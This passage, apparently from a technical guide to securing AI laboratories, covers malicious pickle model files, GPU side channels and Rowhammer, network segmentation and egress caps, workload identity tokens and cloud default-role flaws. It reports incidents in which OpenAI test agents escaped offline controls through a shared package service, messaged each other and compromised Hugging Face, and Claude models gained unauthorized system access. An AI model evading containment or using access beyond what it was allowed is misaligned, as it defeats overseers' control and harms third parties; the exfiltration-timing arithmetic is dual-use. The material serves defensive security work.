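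Anyone who can write the file can therefore add instructions that run with the privileges of whoever loads it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file that deletes everything on the developer's machine. The paper also lists other ways of saving models that carry the same risk, including PyTorch's standard save function, joblib, dill and the H5 format.

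In the example laboratory, the evaluation account loads whatever the training account writes to the weight store. If the files are pickles, a thief with the training account can run any program as the evaluation account. With safetensors, the thief can still choose the weights, and so how the model behaves, but can't choose what the evaluation account's software does. Changing the file format alone makes this arrow on the graph much less useful to a thief.

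Pickle files are still common. On Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to a study cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Part of that growth comes from repositories that offer both pickle and safetensors files. *PickleBall* (2025) counted 1.7 billion monthly downloads from these, and noted that people who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle file for older software. The download counts don't show which file people load.

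The most common defence is to scan the file for suspicious instructions before loading it. The scanner has to interpret the file exactly as the loading program will. *DITTO* points out that ML software can wrap pickle instructions in several kinds of archive, so a scanner must first work out which instructions the loader would run. *PickleFuzzer* looks for differences between implementations of pickle, each of which could let a scanner approve something that the loader treats differently.

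Converting files is a sounder approach. A laboratory can open each outside pickle in a disposable microVM with no credentials or network access, save the weights as safetensors, and destroy the VM. The model registry then accepts only safetensors. The code that defines the model's structure still needs review, since downloaded code can be malicious even when the weights file is safe.

### Sharing an accelerator

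Most accelerators in ML are graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU has its own memory and scheduling, and it depends on a large driver, the kernel software that controls it. An operator can let programs take turns on a GPU, divide its hardware among them, or give each workload whole GPUs.

Time-sharing, in which workloads take turns on a device, gets the most use out of the device and offers the least protection. DeepSeek's platform has a shared mode, in which several containers use one GPU for light work, and an exclusive mode, which reserves a GPU for one container. The choice between them affects security as well as performance, although Huang and colleagues present it as a matter of performance.

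A shared accelerator can expose data left by the previous program. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These devices did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. The researchers used this data to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected.

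Attackers can also exploit the memory chips themselves. Rowhammer is a hardware weakness in which accessing one row of memory cells very frequently flips bits in the rows beside it. Researchers had known of it in ordinary computers since 2014, and *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that it also works on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies rent out. An attacker who flips a bit in the weights of another user's model on the same GPU changes that model without having permission to write to it.

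*GPUBreach* (2026) went further, using bit flips to change the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program owns. That let an ordinary user read and write any of the GPU's memory and then gain higher privileges on the host computer. *GPUThor* (2026) extended Rowhammer to GPUs with error-correcting memory, which operators had relied on to repair flipped bits. All three demonstrations used cards with GDDR6 memory. The largest training accelerators use another type, high-bandwidth memory, and these results don't show whether it is vulnerable.

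Hardware partitions are meant to solve the problems of time-sharing. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), divides a device into instances so that customers can run side by side, separated by hardware. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested MIG on the GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU and moves memory pages between them. They found that programs in separate partitions could signal to each other at about 8,500 bits per second. One channel used counters that the partitions share, and another used the driver's response when a page needs to move.

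At 8,500 bits per second, a program could use such a channel to send a 256-bit encryption key in about 0.03 seconds and a page of a customer's text in a few seconds. Sending the example laboratory's 2 TB of weights would take about 60 years. A covert channel also needs a cooperating program on each side, so the attacker must already have code running next to the secret. The leak between partitions is therefore a minor risk to weights compared with an ordinary stolen credential, but the risk to keys and customer text is a good reason not to put two customers on one GH200.

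Giving a VM a whole GPU avoids most of this. The IOMMU limits which parts of the host's memory the GPU can access, and no other workload uses the GPU's memory at the same time. The operator needs a virtual machine monitor that supports this arrangement. Firecracker, as described in 2020, left out GPU support and the PCI connection that GPUs use. Even with a suitable monitor, two weaknesses remain.

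GPUs in large machines exchange data over fast direct links, and those links can leak information. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and Nazaraliyev (2025) sent signals between two GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink at more than 70,000 bits per second, with errors in 4.78% of bits. They also found leakage between separate VMs on Google Cloud and used it to recognize characters that another user was drawing in a graphics program. An operator who assigns whole GPUs to different customers therefore has to consider which GPUs share a link.

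The GPU driver is the other weakness. The attack in *GPUBreach* worked with the IOMMU switched on, and the paper calls for re-examining how much GPU drivers trust the GPU. Containers that share GPUs also share one driver in the host kernel, so an attacker who takes over that driver controls the machine. gVisor doesn't remove this exposure, because it passes GPU requests on to the host's driver. When a whole GPU is assigned to a VM, the driver runs in the guest's kernel, so an attacker who takes it over still has to escape the VM.

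Containers also need software to connect them to the driver. On NVIDIA systems this is the Container Toolkit, which runs with the host's privileges while a container starts and has had several vulnerabilities. CVE-2024-0132, which NVIDIA fixed in September 2024, let a malicious container image reach the host's file system by exploiting a gap between the toolkit checking something and using it. Sandlock's supervisor avoids this kind of mistake by working from its own copy. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, so it issued another in early 2025 for CVE-2025-23359. In July 2025 it fixed CVE-2025-23266, where the toolkit could load code from a place that the container controlled, which let the container run code on the host with high privileges.

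On a machine that several customers share, any of these flaws could have exposed every customer's models and data. None of them was in the GPU or the Linux kernel, so partitioning the GPU perfectly would not have helped. Moore and Zenla include CVE-2024-0132 among their seven escapes and conclude that running each container in its own VM would have contained the attack, because the attacker would have reached only the guest's files. Their product depends on that argument, but it holds for any VM that contains the toolkit and driver and nothing else of value.

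### Choosing a boundary for each workload

In most cases, two workloads can share a kernel or a GPU if an attacker who broke out of one and into the other would gain nothing new. Otherwise, they need separate GPUs and at least a VM between them. For this purpose, a code-based model file counts as code from whoever supplied it.

Trusted training usually passes the test, because the jobs run code from the laboratory's own researchers and the valuable weights and data are already inside the job. gVisor's guide makes a similar point about databases, where a sandbox brings little benefit if the data an attacker wants is inside it. Ordinary containers on dedicated machines are enough for these jobs, and they avoid slowing down the laboratory's most expensive hardware. They don't stop a researcher from copying weights through a training job, but a stronger sandbox wouldn't either. Jobs from separate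 secret projects fail the test and need separate machines.

Less trusted work must also stay off the training machines. DeepSeek keeps its training code on trusted GPU servers and runs model-written code elsewhere, with a single gateway between the two.

The right boundary for customer fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a customer's examples, depends on what the customer may upload. If customers send only examples and the laboratory runs its own training code, the program that reads the uploaded files is most at risk. Libraries that unpack files can have flaws, as zlib did in OpenSSH, so the file-reading program should run in gVisor or a microVM without access to the weights. The training can then run in a container, with only one customer at a time on each GPU.

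If customers can upload code or pickle files, each one needs a VM with whole GPUs. The operator should give all the GPUs on one set of direct links to the same customer and clear their memory before the next customer arrives. Partitions such as MIG are still useful for dividing a GPU among one customer's own jobs. (Encrypting GPU memory deals mainly with a different adversary, the operator of the machine.)

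Operators should assume that model-written code is hostile and run it in a microVM without a GPU, destroying the VM after each task. The overhead is acceptable because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model and a machine can hold hundreds of these VMs. gVisor is the fallback on rented machines that don't allow virtualization. A process sandbox inside either can keep private files away from the stage that has network access. On a developer's laptop, a process sandbox may be the only practical boundary, and it should at least block access to the developer's credentials.

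Some model-written code needs a GPU, for example when a model is learning to write faster GPU programs. The cautious arrangement is to run this code in a VM with a whole GPU, on a machine that never holds weights or customer data. DeepSeek runs such programs in containers that it reuses, and Huang and colleagues describe the cleanup between tasks as best-effort. Reusing containers is cheaper and may be acceptable if every task belongs to the same laboratory. But a file left over from one task could help the model with the next, which would make the score wrong even if nothing had escaped the container.

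## Separating networks and limiting what can leave

A program in a perfect sandbox can still do harm over the network. It can request files it should not read if the sandbox lets it connect to a storage server, and it can send out whatever it has read if the sandbox lets it connect to the internet. An engineer who has isolated the workloads on each machine still has to decide which machines can exchange data, in which direction and how fast.

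### Segments, default-deny rules and air gaps

A network segment is a group of machines that exchange data freely with one another but reach everything else through a gateway. The gateway is usually a firewall, which compares each new connection with a list of rules. Under a default-deny policy, the firewall blocks every connection that no rule allows. (This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing by default, applied to networks.)

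Suppose the example laboratory sets up six segments: the researchers' workstations, the training cluster with its data and code, the weight store, the model registry, the evaluation sandbox and the serving system. Each segment could open connections to the five others, for 30 possible routes, but the work requires only seven. Workstations need to reach the training cluster and the registry. The training cluster and the serving system each need to reach the weight store and the registry, and the evaluation sandbox needs to reach the weight store. A default-deny policy blocks the other 23 routes. If the registry software has an unknown flaw, an intruder in the evaluation sandbox can't exploit it directly, because the sandbox has no route to the registry.

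A firewall rule controls which machines may open a connection, but once it is open, data can flow both ways. A job that connects only to download a file can still send information out in its request. Even looking up an internet address sends a name to another machine, and that name can contain a message. Administrators tend to leave these lookups open because almost every program needs them, but the NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues reprint in the SL5 draft extends flow control to them.

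Machines that need something from outside can use a proxy, a program that makes requests for them. The proxy can restrict which sites they reach, inspect what comes back and keep a log. But it needs the outside access that those machines lack, so anyone who takes it over can also reach the outside. Like the privileged monitor in OpenSSH, it should be small and accept only a few kinds of request.

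A one-way link is stricter. It is typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software at either end can send anything back. Because the sender gets no confirmation that data arrived, it has to repeat the data or add error-correcting information. An inward link suits a secret network because it lets training data in and nothing out, though it can also let in poisoned data. An outward link suits security logs, since an intruder can't use it to get into the system that stores them.

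An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks. People carry data across on drives, so the protection depends on them and the drives rather than on firewall software. Equipment gives off faint radio signals and disturbs the power supply, so Thiergart and colleagues also require shielded rooms and conditioned power.

### The layout of the SL5 draft

The draft puts everything sensitive on one air-gapped network, the SL5 Network, where a company develops, trains and internally uses its most capable models. The weight enclaves are smaller zones inside it, where the company trains, runs, fine-tunes and studies those models.

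Inside an enclave, the accelerators enforce the rule about signed code by checking each signature before they run anything. An attacker who controls the host machine might still export data by combining several approved operations. Thiergart and colleagues note that current accelerators cannot stop this, and suggest firmware that enforces an approved order of operations, or larger blocks of code verified as a whole.

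The draft lets unreviewed experiments run outside the enclaves, in the rest of the SL5 Network, on physical or virtual machines with few privileges. When a protected model writes such an experiment, the model stays in its enclave.

| Area | What it holds | Code that may run | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Protected weights and the programs that handle them directly | Tested and signed code only | Controlled link to the wider SL5 Network, with a hard cap on outbound data |
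| Wider SL5 Network | Research tools, less capable models, staff access points | Approved code, plus unreviewed experiments in confined machines | Encrypted links between the company's own sites, none to outside networks |
| Staging area | Outside data awaiting checks | Screening software | Physically separate, passing on only data that clears screening |

All data enters through the staging area, where automated tools screen it and people review what the tools flag or can't classify. The company records which version of the tools checked each item so that it can repeat the check when the tools improve.

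The SL5 Network can span several data centres and offices. Each link between sites passes through at least two encryptors in series, so someone tapping the line has to defeat both. The encryptors come from different suppliers because a flaw in one supplier's firmware is unlikely to appear in the other's. Traffic from an enclave also travels in hardened, alarmed conduit once it leaves the secure area, although government rules for secret facilities require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic. An encryptor is meant to shut its link down if it fails, and the draft leaves open how to provide spare capacity when that happens.

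"Air-gapped" slightly overstates the isolation. The links between sites cross ground that the company may not control, so isolation there depends on the encryptors. The draft also calls the enclaves air-gapped, although they accept code and answer queries from the wider network.

No network link may join two enclaves directly, and each enclave must fit in one facility. Any transfer above an enclave's outbound limit has to go on encrypted physical media. A courier who delivers a 2 TB drive in a day moves data as fast as a continuous 185 Mbit/s connection. Each transfer becomes a deliberate act that people can check, but the drive is one more complete copy of the weights to guard.

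The SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts, so a model inside it can't serve customers over the internet. The draft assumes that the value of the best models will increasingly come from internal research. A company that also wants to sell access to such a model would need another copy outside the network, and a thief would probably target that copy instead.

### How long it takes to remove the weights

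The outbound cap is the simplest control in the draft, and a reader can check it with one division:

time to remove the weights = size in bits / permitted rate

The example laboratory's 2 TB of weights is 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Transferring them takes about 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, and about 185 days at 1 Mbit/s.

A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights. The laboratory stores each parameter in 16 bits, so rounding each to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size. This makes the model somewhat worse, which a thief may accept.

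| Permitted rate | Full weights (2 TB) | Compressed to a quarter (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

An engineer should therefore base the cap on the smallest version of the model worth stealing. For removal to take at least a year, the cap would need to be about 0.5 Mbit/s for the full weights and 0.13 Mbit/s for the compressed ones. It also has to cover the combined traffic from every exit. If five enclaves each hold a copy and each may send 1 Mbit/s, an intruder in all five can take a fifth of the full weights from each and finish in 37 days.

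Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft and every other measure has failed. They don't say how high the cap should be, and list that among their open questions. Their method depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, a company needs other controls.

Whether it is true depends on how many people use the model. A token of English text is about four characters, or 32 bits. If a model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, each user needs 1.6 kbit/s, so a cap of 1 Mbit/s can serve 625 people at once, which might be enough for a research group. A public service with a million simultaneous users would need 1.6 Gbit/s, and a cap that high could let the full weights leave in under three hours. The cap is therefore far more useful for a model used only inside a company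 than for one sold widely.

The draft suggests several ways to shrink outputs. The enclave can remove the model's intermediate reasoning before it releases an answer, combine many results into a summary, or send only a high-level plan for a less capable model outside to carry out. If nine tenths of the tokens are reasoning, removing them lets the company cut the output cap to a tenth, which makes a theft take ten times as long. Systems that need large volumes of output can move inside the enclave, where their traffic doesn't count against the cap.

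As with the covert channels between GPU partitions, a low transfer rate does very little to protect small secrets, such as an encryption key or a page describing a new training technique. A patient thief can also hide data inside legitimate outputs, which is one reason the draft recommends monitoring as well.

Anthropic has used limits of this kind since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. Its "egress bandwidth controls" limit how much data can leave the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these controls as preliminary and, unlike most of its other new measures, experimental.

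Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that removing the weights undetected would be very difficult, which implies that the limits weren't that low in May 2025. A more immediate benefit came from setting the limits, which required staff to find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic said in its announcement that this work improved its detection and response. The company also said it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks, and that the limits would help it prepare.

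Neither document gives a rate, so outsiders can't put Anthropic's cap into the formula. The stricter rules also excluded attacks by states that specifically target the company, so the limits were not meant to reach SL5. Anthropic has since covered the subject in its risk reports, one of which has an appendix on model weight security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post on the second of these reports, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This matters for network limits because a misaligned model would start inside them.

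### How shared services undo the separation

Sandboxes can communicate through a shared server even when a network diagram shows no routes between them. If a thousand sandboxes download software from the same server, and each can write something there that the others can read, the server creates 999,000 one-way channels between them. If the server also has internet access, any sandbox that can influence the server's requests has a route to the internet.

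An engineer can find this with the reach calculation by listing each shared service as a principal. Besides package servers, the list should include identity systems, job schedulers, log collectors, storage and address lookup. People often leave these out because they think of them as background infrastructure.

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to keep them offline and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was a research model that the company never intended to release. Runs that were meant to be separate shared a package service and a credential for it, and this architectural fault let the agents exchange messages and reach the internet.

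OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged network scanning. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and to agents' use of the package service, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

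The service failed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. Over the next two days OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new research workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. Tests resumed on 7 July. But the service was still shared, and on 8 July agents were again using it to exchange messages and reach the internet. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

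This is OpenAI's own account, although it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, viewed the architecture similarly. It said the whole escalation ran through one shared piece of infrastructure with broader access than it needed, and recommended strict egress limits and narrow, short-lived credentials.

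An egress cap alone would not have prevented the intrusion, because messages, requests and stolen credentials are small enough to pass through it. The intrusion's dates are still a useful check on the calculation above. Agents first reached the internet through the service on 26 May, 54 days before the alert on 19 July that led OpenAI to uncover the full intrusion. They were looking for answers to their test tasks, not weights, but a thief who stayed unnoticed for that long could have removed the example laboratory's compressed weights through a 1 Mbit/s cap with about a week left.

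OpenAI is designing its repairs on the assumption that an attacker could compromise any single workload, service or machine. The company is limiting outbound access across its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations. The limit also covers indirect routes through shared services and private links. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly. If they need web material, they can get it only from a service that holds cached copies.

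OpenAI now controls the network access of high-risk code at two separate layers, the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. Gateways and independent firewalls enforce the rules, and further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own boundary. The code must run in virtual machines. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these machines can still reach. This change addresses the original fault most directly. It has added monitoring as well, including checks for unusual volumes of traffic.

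Much of this was still under way in late August, when OpenAI said that some research workloads were slowly resuming and others needed further upgrades. The design seems sound, but its strength depends on the layers being independent. For example, two firewalls that take their rules from the same administrator account would both fail if someone stole that account.

The example laboratory could split its package service between two machines. The first has internet access and fetches and checks approved packages, but accepts no requests from sandboxes. It sends the packages over a one-way link to the second machine, which has no route to the internet. Sandboxes can read from the second machine but not write to it. A flaw in that machine could still let sandboxes exchange messages, so high-risk tests should have a separate copy of it. Researchers would have to wait for any package the first machine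 had not already fetched.

Sometimes a model can reach outside systems because the network boundary was left open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had left the models with internet access. The SL5 draft requires regular exfiltration tests, which could reveal such an opening before a model uses it.

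### The cost to research

Isolation this strict could slow research so much that a company falls behind its competitors or quietly stops following the rules. The draft's physical requirements alone would change how researchers work. Thiergart and colleagues would require every access point to the SL5 Network to be in a secure area with no wireless devices, cameras or video calls, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Only people with the highest internal clearance could enter without an escort. Two authorized people would have to be present at all times, so a researcher who wanted to check an experiment at midnight would have to go in and find a colleague.

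OpenAI's experience offers some evidence of how much tightening security can disrupt research. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety work, and still had its largest planned training run on hold when it published its account on 26 August. It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* also reports that OpenAI was tightening its controls even though this slowed research. However, OpenAI was rebuilding a running system after a failure, and the pause was partly a response to the capabilities of a coming model. Its experience is therefore little evidence of the daily burden of working in a system that engineers isolated from the start. If anything, it supports the draft's argument for planning such measures years ahead.

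The draft answers the objection mainly by separating the enclaves from the wider network. Only code that touches the weights has to be tested and signed, so researchers and models can try other new code quickly. Thiergart and colleagues accept that some requirements depart sharply from current practice and say that evidence from laboratories could change them.

This works well for experiments on small models, new training methods and data processing. It helps less for people who need the weights themselves, and the ban on interactive coding already slows them down.

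It also runs into the egress limit in the draft's main scenario, a company close to fully automating its AI research. Suppose 100,000 copies of a protected model each send out 50 tokens a second to run experiments. Together they need 160 Mbit/s, enough for the full weights to leave in 28 hours. Removing nine tenths of the tokens before they cross the boundary extends that to nearly 12 days, or about three days if the weights are compressed. The company could run fewer copies, put more of the experimental machinery inside the enclave, or rely more on the outer air gap, which a thief would still have to cross after getting the weights out of the enclave. Each option gives up some of the speed or security that the division was supposed to provide.

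Training across several sites is harder still. In the usual method, each group of accelerators calculates a model update, and the groups combine their updates before the next step. An uncompressed update contains one number for each parameter, so at the same precision it is as large as the weights. If two sites exchange a full update once a day, they need a 185 Mbit/s link, and anyone able to send the weights over that link could do so in a day. Compressing the updates a hundredfold reduces the required speed to 1.85 Mbit/s. At that speed, sending the full weights would take 100 days, and sending compressed weights would take 25.

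The draft avoids this problem by banning direct links between enclaves, which makes such training slow or impossible. It offers one speculative alternative, in which sites run reinforcement learning separately and combine their updates once a day using drives carried by hand. Nobody knows yet whether that would work well enough for the largest models.

The ban might be stricter than necessary. Both ends of the link would be inside secure enclaves, so an outside thief would have to read or divert the traffic between them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any number of encryptors in series can prevent a leading state from doing that over a long distance, and they ask for security analysis and new training methods. If the encryptors aren't good enough and the drives are too slow, a company that wants SL5 would have to fit each large training run into a single facility.

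## Giving each workload its own identity

A firewall rule can let the training cluster reach the weight store, but the weight store must still identify the calling program and check what it is allowed to do. Each program therefore needs a service account and a credential that proves it may use that account. How much a thief gains from a stolen credential depends largely on the type of credential.

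### Keys in files and tokens on request

The older kind of credential is a key, a long random string that an engineer creates once and saves in a file. The program sends the key with each request. Anyone who copies the file can use the key from another machine until somebody revokes it.

Keys also get copied into many places. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* describes, one agent's shell start-up file held 12 keys, including one for GitHub, where programmers store code. On another agent's machine, every program could read the file that held all of that agent's credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites the security company GitGuardian, which counted 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024. The count comes from a vendor and includes some keys that no longer worked, but other research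 found that many keys stay valid long after they leak.

The newer kind of credential is a token, a signed statement of identity that a program receives while running and that expires within minutes or hours. The first request is the hard part, because if the program needs a stored secret to make it, the engineer still has a key in a file. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, avoids this by having the platform identify the program, so the program needs no secret of its own.

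### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a training job in the example laboratory needs its latest checkpoint. The laboratory uses SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, which consists of a central server that signs identities and a helper program on each machine. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes how the server comes to trust the helper and the helper comes to trust the job. The whole exchange goes like this:

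1. When a machine joins the cluster, its helper proves to the server which machine it is, for example with a document from the cloud provider or a security chip.
2. The job starts and asks the helper for an identity. It presents no password. The interface is unauthenticated by design, so the helper serves only programs on its own machine.
3. The helper asks the operating system and Kubernetes which program is calling, and compares the answer with rules that an administrator wrote in advance.
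4. The server signs a token with three important fields: a subject (spiffe://lab.example/training/run-17), an audience (the weight store) and an expiry time one hour away.
5. The job sends the token to the weight store with its request.
6. The weight store checks the signature, the audience and the expiry time. It then looks up the subject in its own list of permissions and allows or refuses the request.

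The audience field protects the weight store from other services. Without it, an intruder in the model registry could collect the tokens that jobs send there and use them to read weights.

SPIFFE only identifies the workload making a request. A separate permission list determines what that workload may access, so a laboratory could run SPIRE perfectly and still give every workload access to everything.

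If the storage belongs to a cloud company, the company's token service checks the laboratory's token and exchanges it for a short-lived cloud credential. This exchange is called OpenID Connect federation, after the identity standard it uses. HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, offers a similar exchange. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a workload with a SPIFFE identity can fetch an ordinary key from Vault without already holding another key.

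SPIFFE also has a certificate form, in which the program proves that it holds a private key without sending the key, so someone who reads the traffic or a log gets nothing reusable. Between the laboratory's own machines, this is safer than a plain token, which works for anyone who holds it.

Both forms concentrate trust in fewer places. The SPIRE server can sign any identity, so the privilege map needs an arrow from it to every account. An attacker who controls a machine's kernel can impersonate every workload on that machine. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, notes that the method relies on controlling the infrastructure, so it suits a company's cluster much better than a program on someone else's laptop.

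### How long a stolen credential works

Suppose a credential lasts for a time L and a thief is equally likely to steal it at any moment in that period. If the theft happens at time t, the credential works for another L − t. The average over all possible moments is:

average time left = (1/L) × ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2

A one-hour token therefore gives the thief 30 minutes on average, and a 90-day key gives 45 days, which is 2,160 times as long.

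This combines with the network limits. The laboratory's 2 TB of weights takes about 27 minutes to transfer at 10 Gbit/s. A thief with a stolen one-hour token can finish only if at least 27 minutes remain, which happens in about 56% of cases. At 1 Gbit/s the transfer takes 4.4 hours, so no single one-hour token is enough. With a 90-day key, even a cap of 1 Mbit/s leaves the thief a 49% chance of removing the weights compressed to a quarter of their size, which takes 46 days. (These figures assume that nobody notices and that the store cuts off a transfer when the credential expires. Some services check only when a transfer begins.)

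The formula applies to a thief who has only a copy of the token, perhaps from a log or an error report. An intruder who controls the program can request a new token whenever the old one expires, so expiry limits only how long access continues after the intruder loses control of the program.

Short lifetimes also make every program depend on the issuer. A program that renews its one-hour token halfway through can keep working through an issuer outage of at least 30 minutes, while one with a five-minute token may have only two and a half. A 90-day training run that renews its token every 30 minutes needs about 4,320 renewals, and a failed renewal could stop it from saving a checkpoint. Software has to handle renewals and failures automatically, or engineers will go back to keys. Some agent protocols recommend short lifetimes but don't require them, according to *Security Analysis of Agentic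 AI Communication Protocols* (2025), so a thief might use one stolen token to repeat a hotel booking for hours.

### Splitting the laboratory's accounts

The example laboratory ran all its training jobs under one account, which could read every checkpoint. It can use tokens to give each run its own identity with little extra work.

| Identity | Minimum permissions | What a thief with its token still can't do |
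|---|---|---|
| Training, one per run | Read the run's data and code, read and write its own checkpoints, submit registry entries | Read other runs' checkpoints or approve a version |
| Evaluation, one per test | Read the version under test, add scores to a results folder | Change any weights or reach the registry |
| Registry | Read the results folder, store new entries as unapproved, record the approver's decisions | Read or alter weights |
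| Serving, one per site | Read approved versions and their entries | Write anything |

If 40 runs each have their own identity, a token stolen from one exposes only that run's checkpoints. In the OpenAI incident, by contrast, the runs shared a credential. Separate identities also make the logs useful, because each entry shows which run read a file.

The registry account is still a weak point because anyone who steals its token can mark any version as approved. The serving software should therefore also check a signature from the approver. The registry now collects scores from the results folder, so the laboratory has to add an eighth network route.

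Anyone who can start a program under an identity has nearly all of that identity's access. Researchers should therefore be able to start jobs under training identities but not under the serving identity, which only the deployment system should use. Separate identities make work that spans several workloads harder. For example, a researcher who wants to compare checkpoints from two runs needs a third identity that can read both.

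### A storage link valid until 2051

In July 2020, Microsoft researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub with a link for downloading them from Azure, the company's cloud. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which gives anyone with the link access to storage. This token covered the whole storage account and let users overwrite and delete files, although its creator could have limited it to reading the model files.

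The security company Wiz found the link in June 2023. Its report, *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, describes 38 TB of private data in the account, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Someone with the link could also have altered the models and, because they were pickle files, added malicious code to them. Microsoft (2023) said the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

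The original token expired on 5 October 2021. The next day, someone replaced it with one that lasted until October 2051, presumably to avoid having to renew it. Microsoft now recommends lifetimes of an hour or less, but a download link in public instructions has to work for longer than that. Wiz suggests keeping public files in a separate storage account, which addresses the cause more directly because even a badly configured token could then expose only files meant for outsiders.

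Detection also failed. A user creates this type of SAS token on their own computer by signing it with the account's key, so Azure keeps no record of it and administrators can't list such tokens. To cancel one, they must replace the account key, which also cancels every other token signed with it. Microsoft's scanner had found this link, but the company wrongly classed it as a false positive.

### Default roles in cloud ML services

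Cloud companies often create a service account automatically when a customer first uses one of their products. To make sure the product works, they may give the account far more access than it needs.

Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles*, covered in The Hacker News' *AWS Default IAM Roles* (May 2025), examined several default roles at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The default role in SageMaker, AWS's ML service, could read and write every storage bucket (a top-level folder) in the customer's account. Roles in Glue and EMR, two data-processing services, had similar access.

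Aqua's researchers built a malicious model and published it on Hugging Face. It included a code file that SageMaker ran automatically when it loaded the model, even if the user had set the option meant to block remote code. Running under the default role, the code searched for the buckets where Glue keeps its scripts and added a backdoor to the scripts. The next Glue job to run one of them would expose its own credentials to the attacker. An attacker could then gain control of the whole account by altering the templates that administrators use to set up cloud resources.

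This is the pattern from the privilege map, in which one principal can write something that another executes. A customer looking only at the service names would have seen no connection between loading a model and running a data-processing job.

AWS narrowed the default roles and emailed affected customers, who had to fix the roles they already had. Aqua found the same excessive permission in the source code of Ray, an open-source framework for spreading ML work across machines, whose developers had not replied when Aqua published. (Aqua sells a tool that searches for such roles, but AWS's changes support its findings.)

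Google's Vertex AI had a comparable problem. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, deployed an agent there containing a malicious tool. Whenever someone called the agent, the tool requested the agent's token from the cloud's metadata service, an internal address that supplies credentials to running programs. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports that the token could read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download private software images belonging to Google. Its scopes (limits on which services a token can address) included Gmail and Google Drive, although the account lacked the separate permission needed to use them.

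The Hacker News (2026) reported the findings in March. Google clarified its documentation and advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own. It also confirmed that the account could not alter the production images. Such changes would have put other customers at risk. XM Cyber, another security company, found two more ways for a Vertex AI user with few permissions to take over a powerful default account. Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended".

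AWS and Google already gave running workloads temporary credentials, and in the Vertex AI case the malicious tool could fetch a new one on every call. The permissions attached to the credentials were too broad, and no expiry time would have fixed that. Both companies seem to treat narrowing those permissions as partly the customer's job, so a laboratory should create its own account for each managed service before first using it. The laboratory can also run a tool that proves properties of access policies, such as that no outside identity can read a bucket.

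### Agents that act for people

A training job acts for the laboratory, but an AI agent often acts for an individual user. If the agent uses that person's own credential, it can do everything the person can, and no one can tell from the logs which of them acted. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a common version of this problem, in which add-on instructions and scripts for an agent run directly on the user's computer and can read the cloud credentials saved there.

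Giving the agent its own powerful account creates a different problem, the confused deputy. In Norm Hardy's original example, from 1988, a compiler had permission to write to a system directory that also held the billing records. A user who had no access to those records told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler's access to the directory and the user's choice of an output file were both legitimate, but the system did not check whether the user had permission to write to that file.

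OAuth, the standard behind most "log in with" buttons, has an extension called token exchange that makes this connection. The agent sends the issuer two tokens, one for the user and one for itself. It gets back a short-lived token that names both and covers only the current task. A careful resource then allows:

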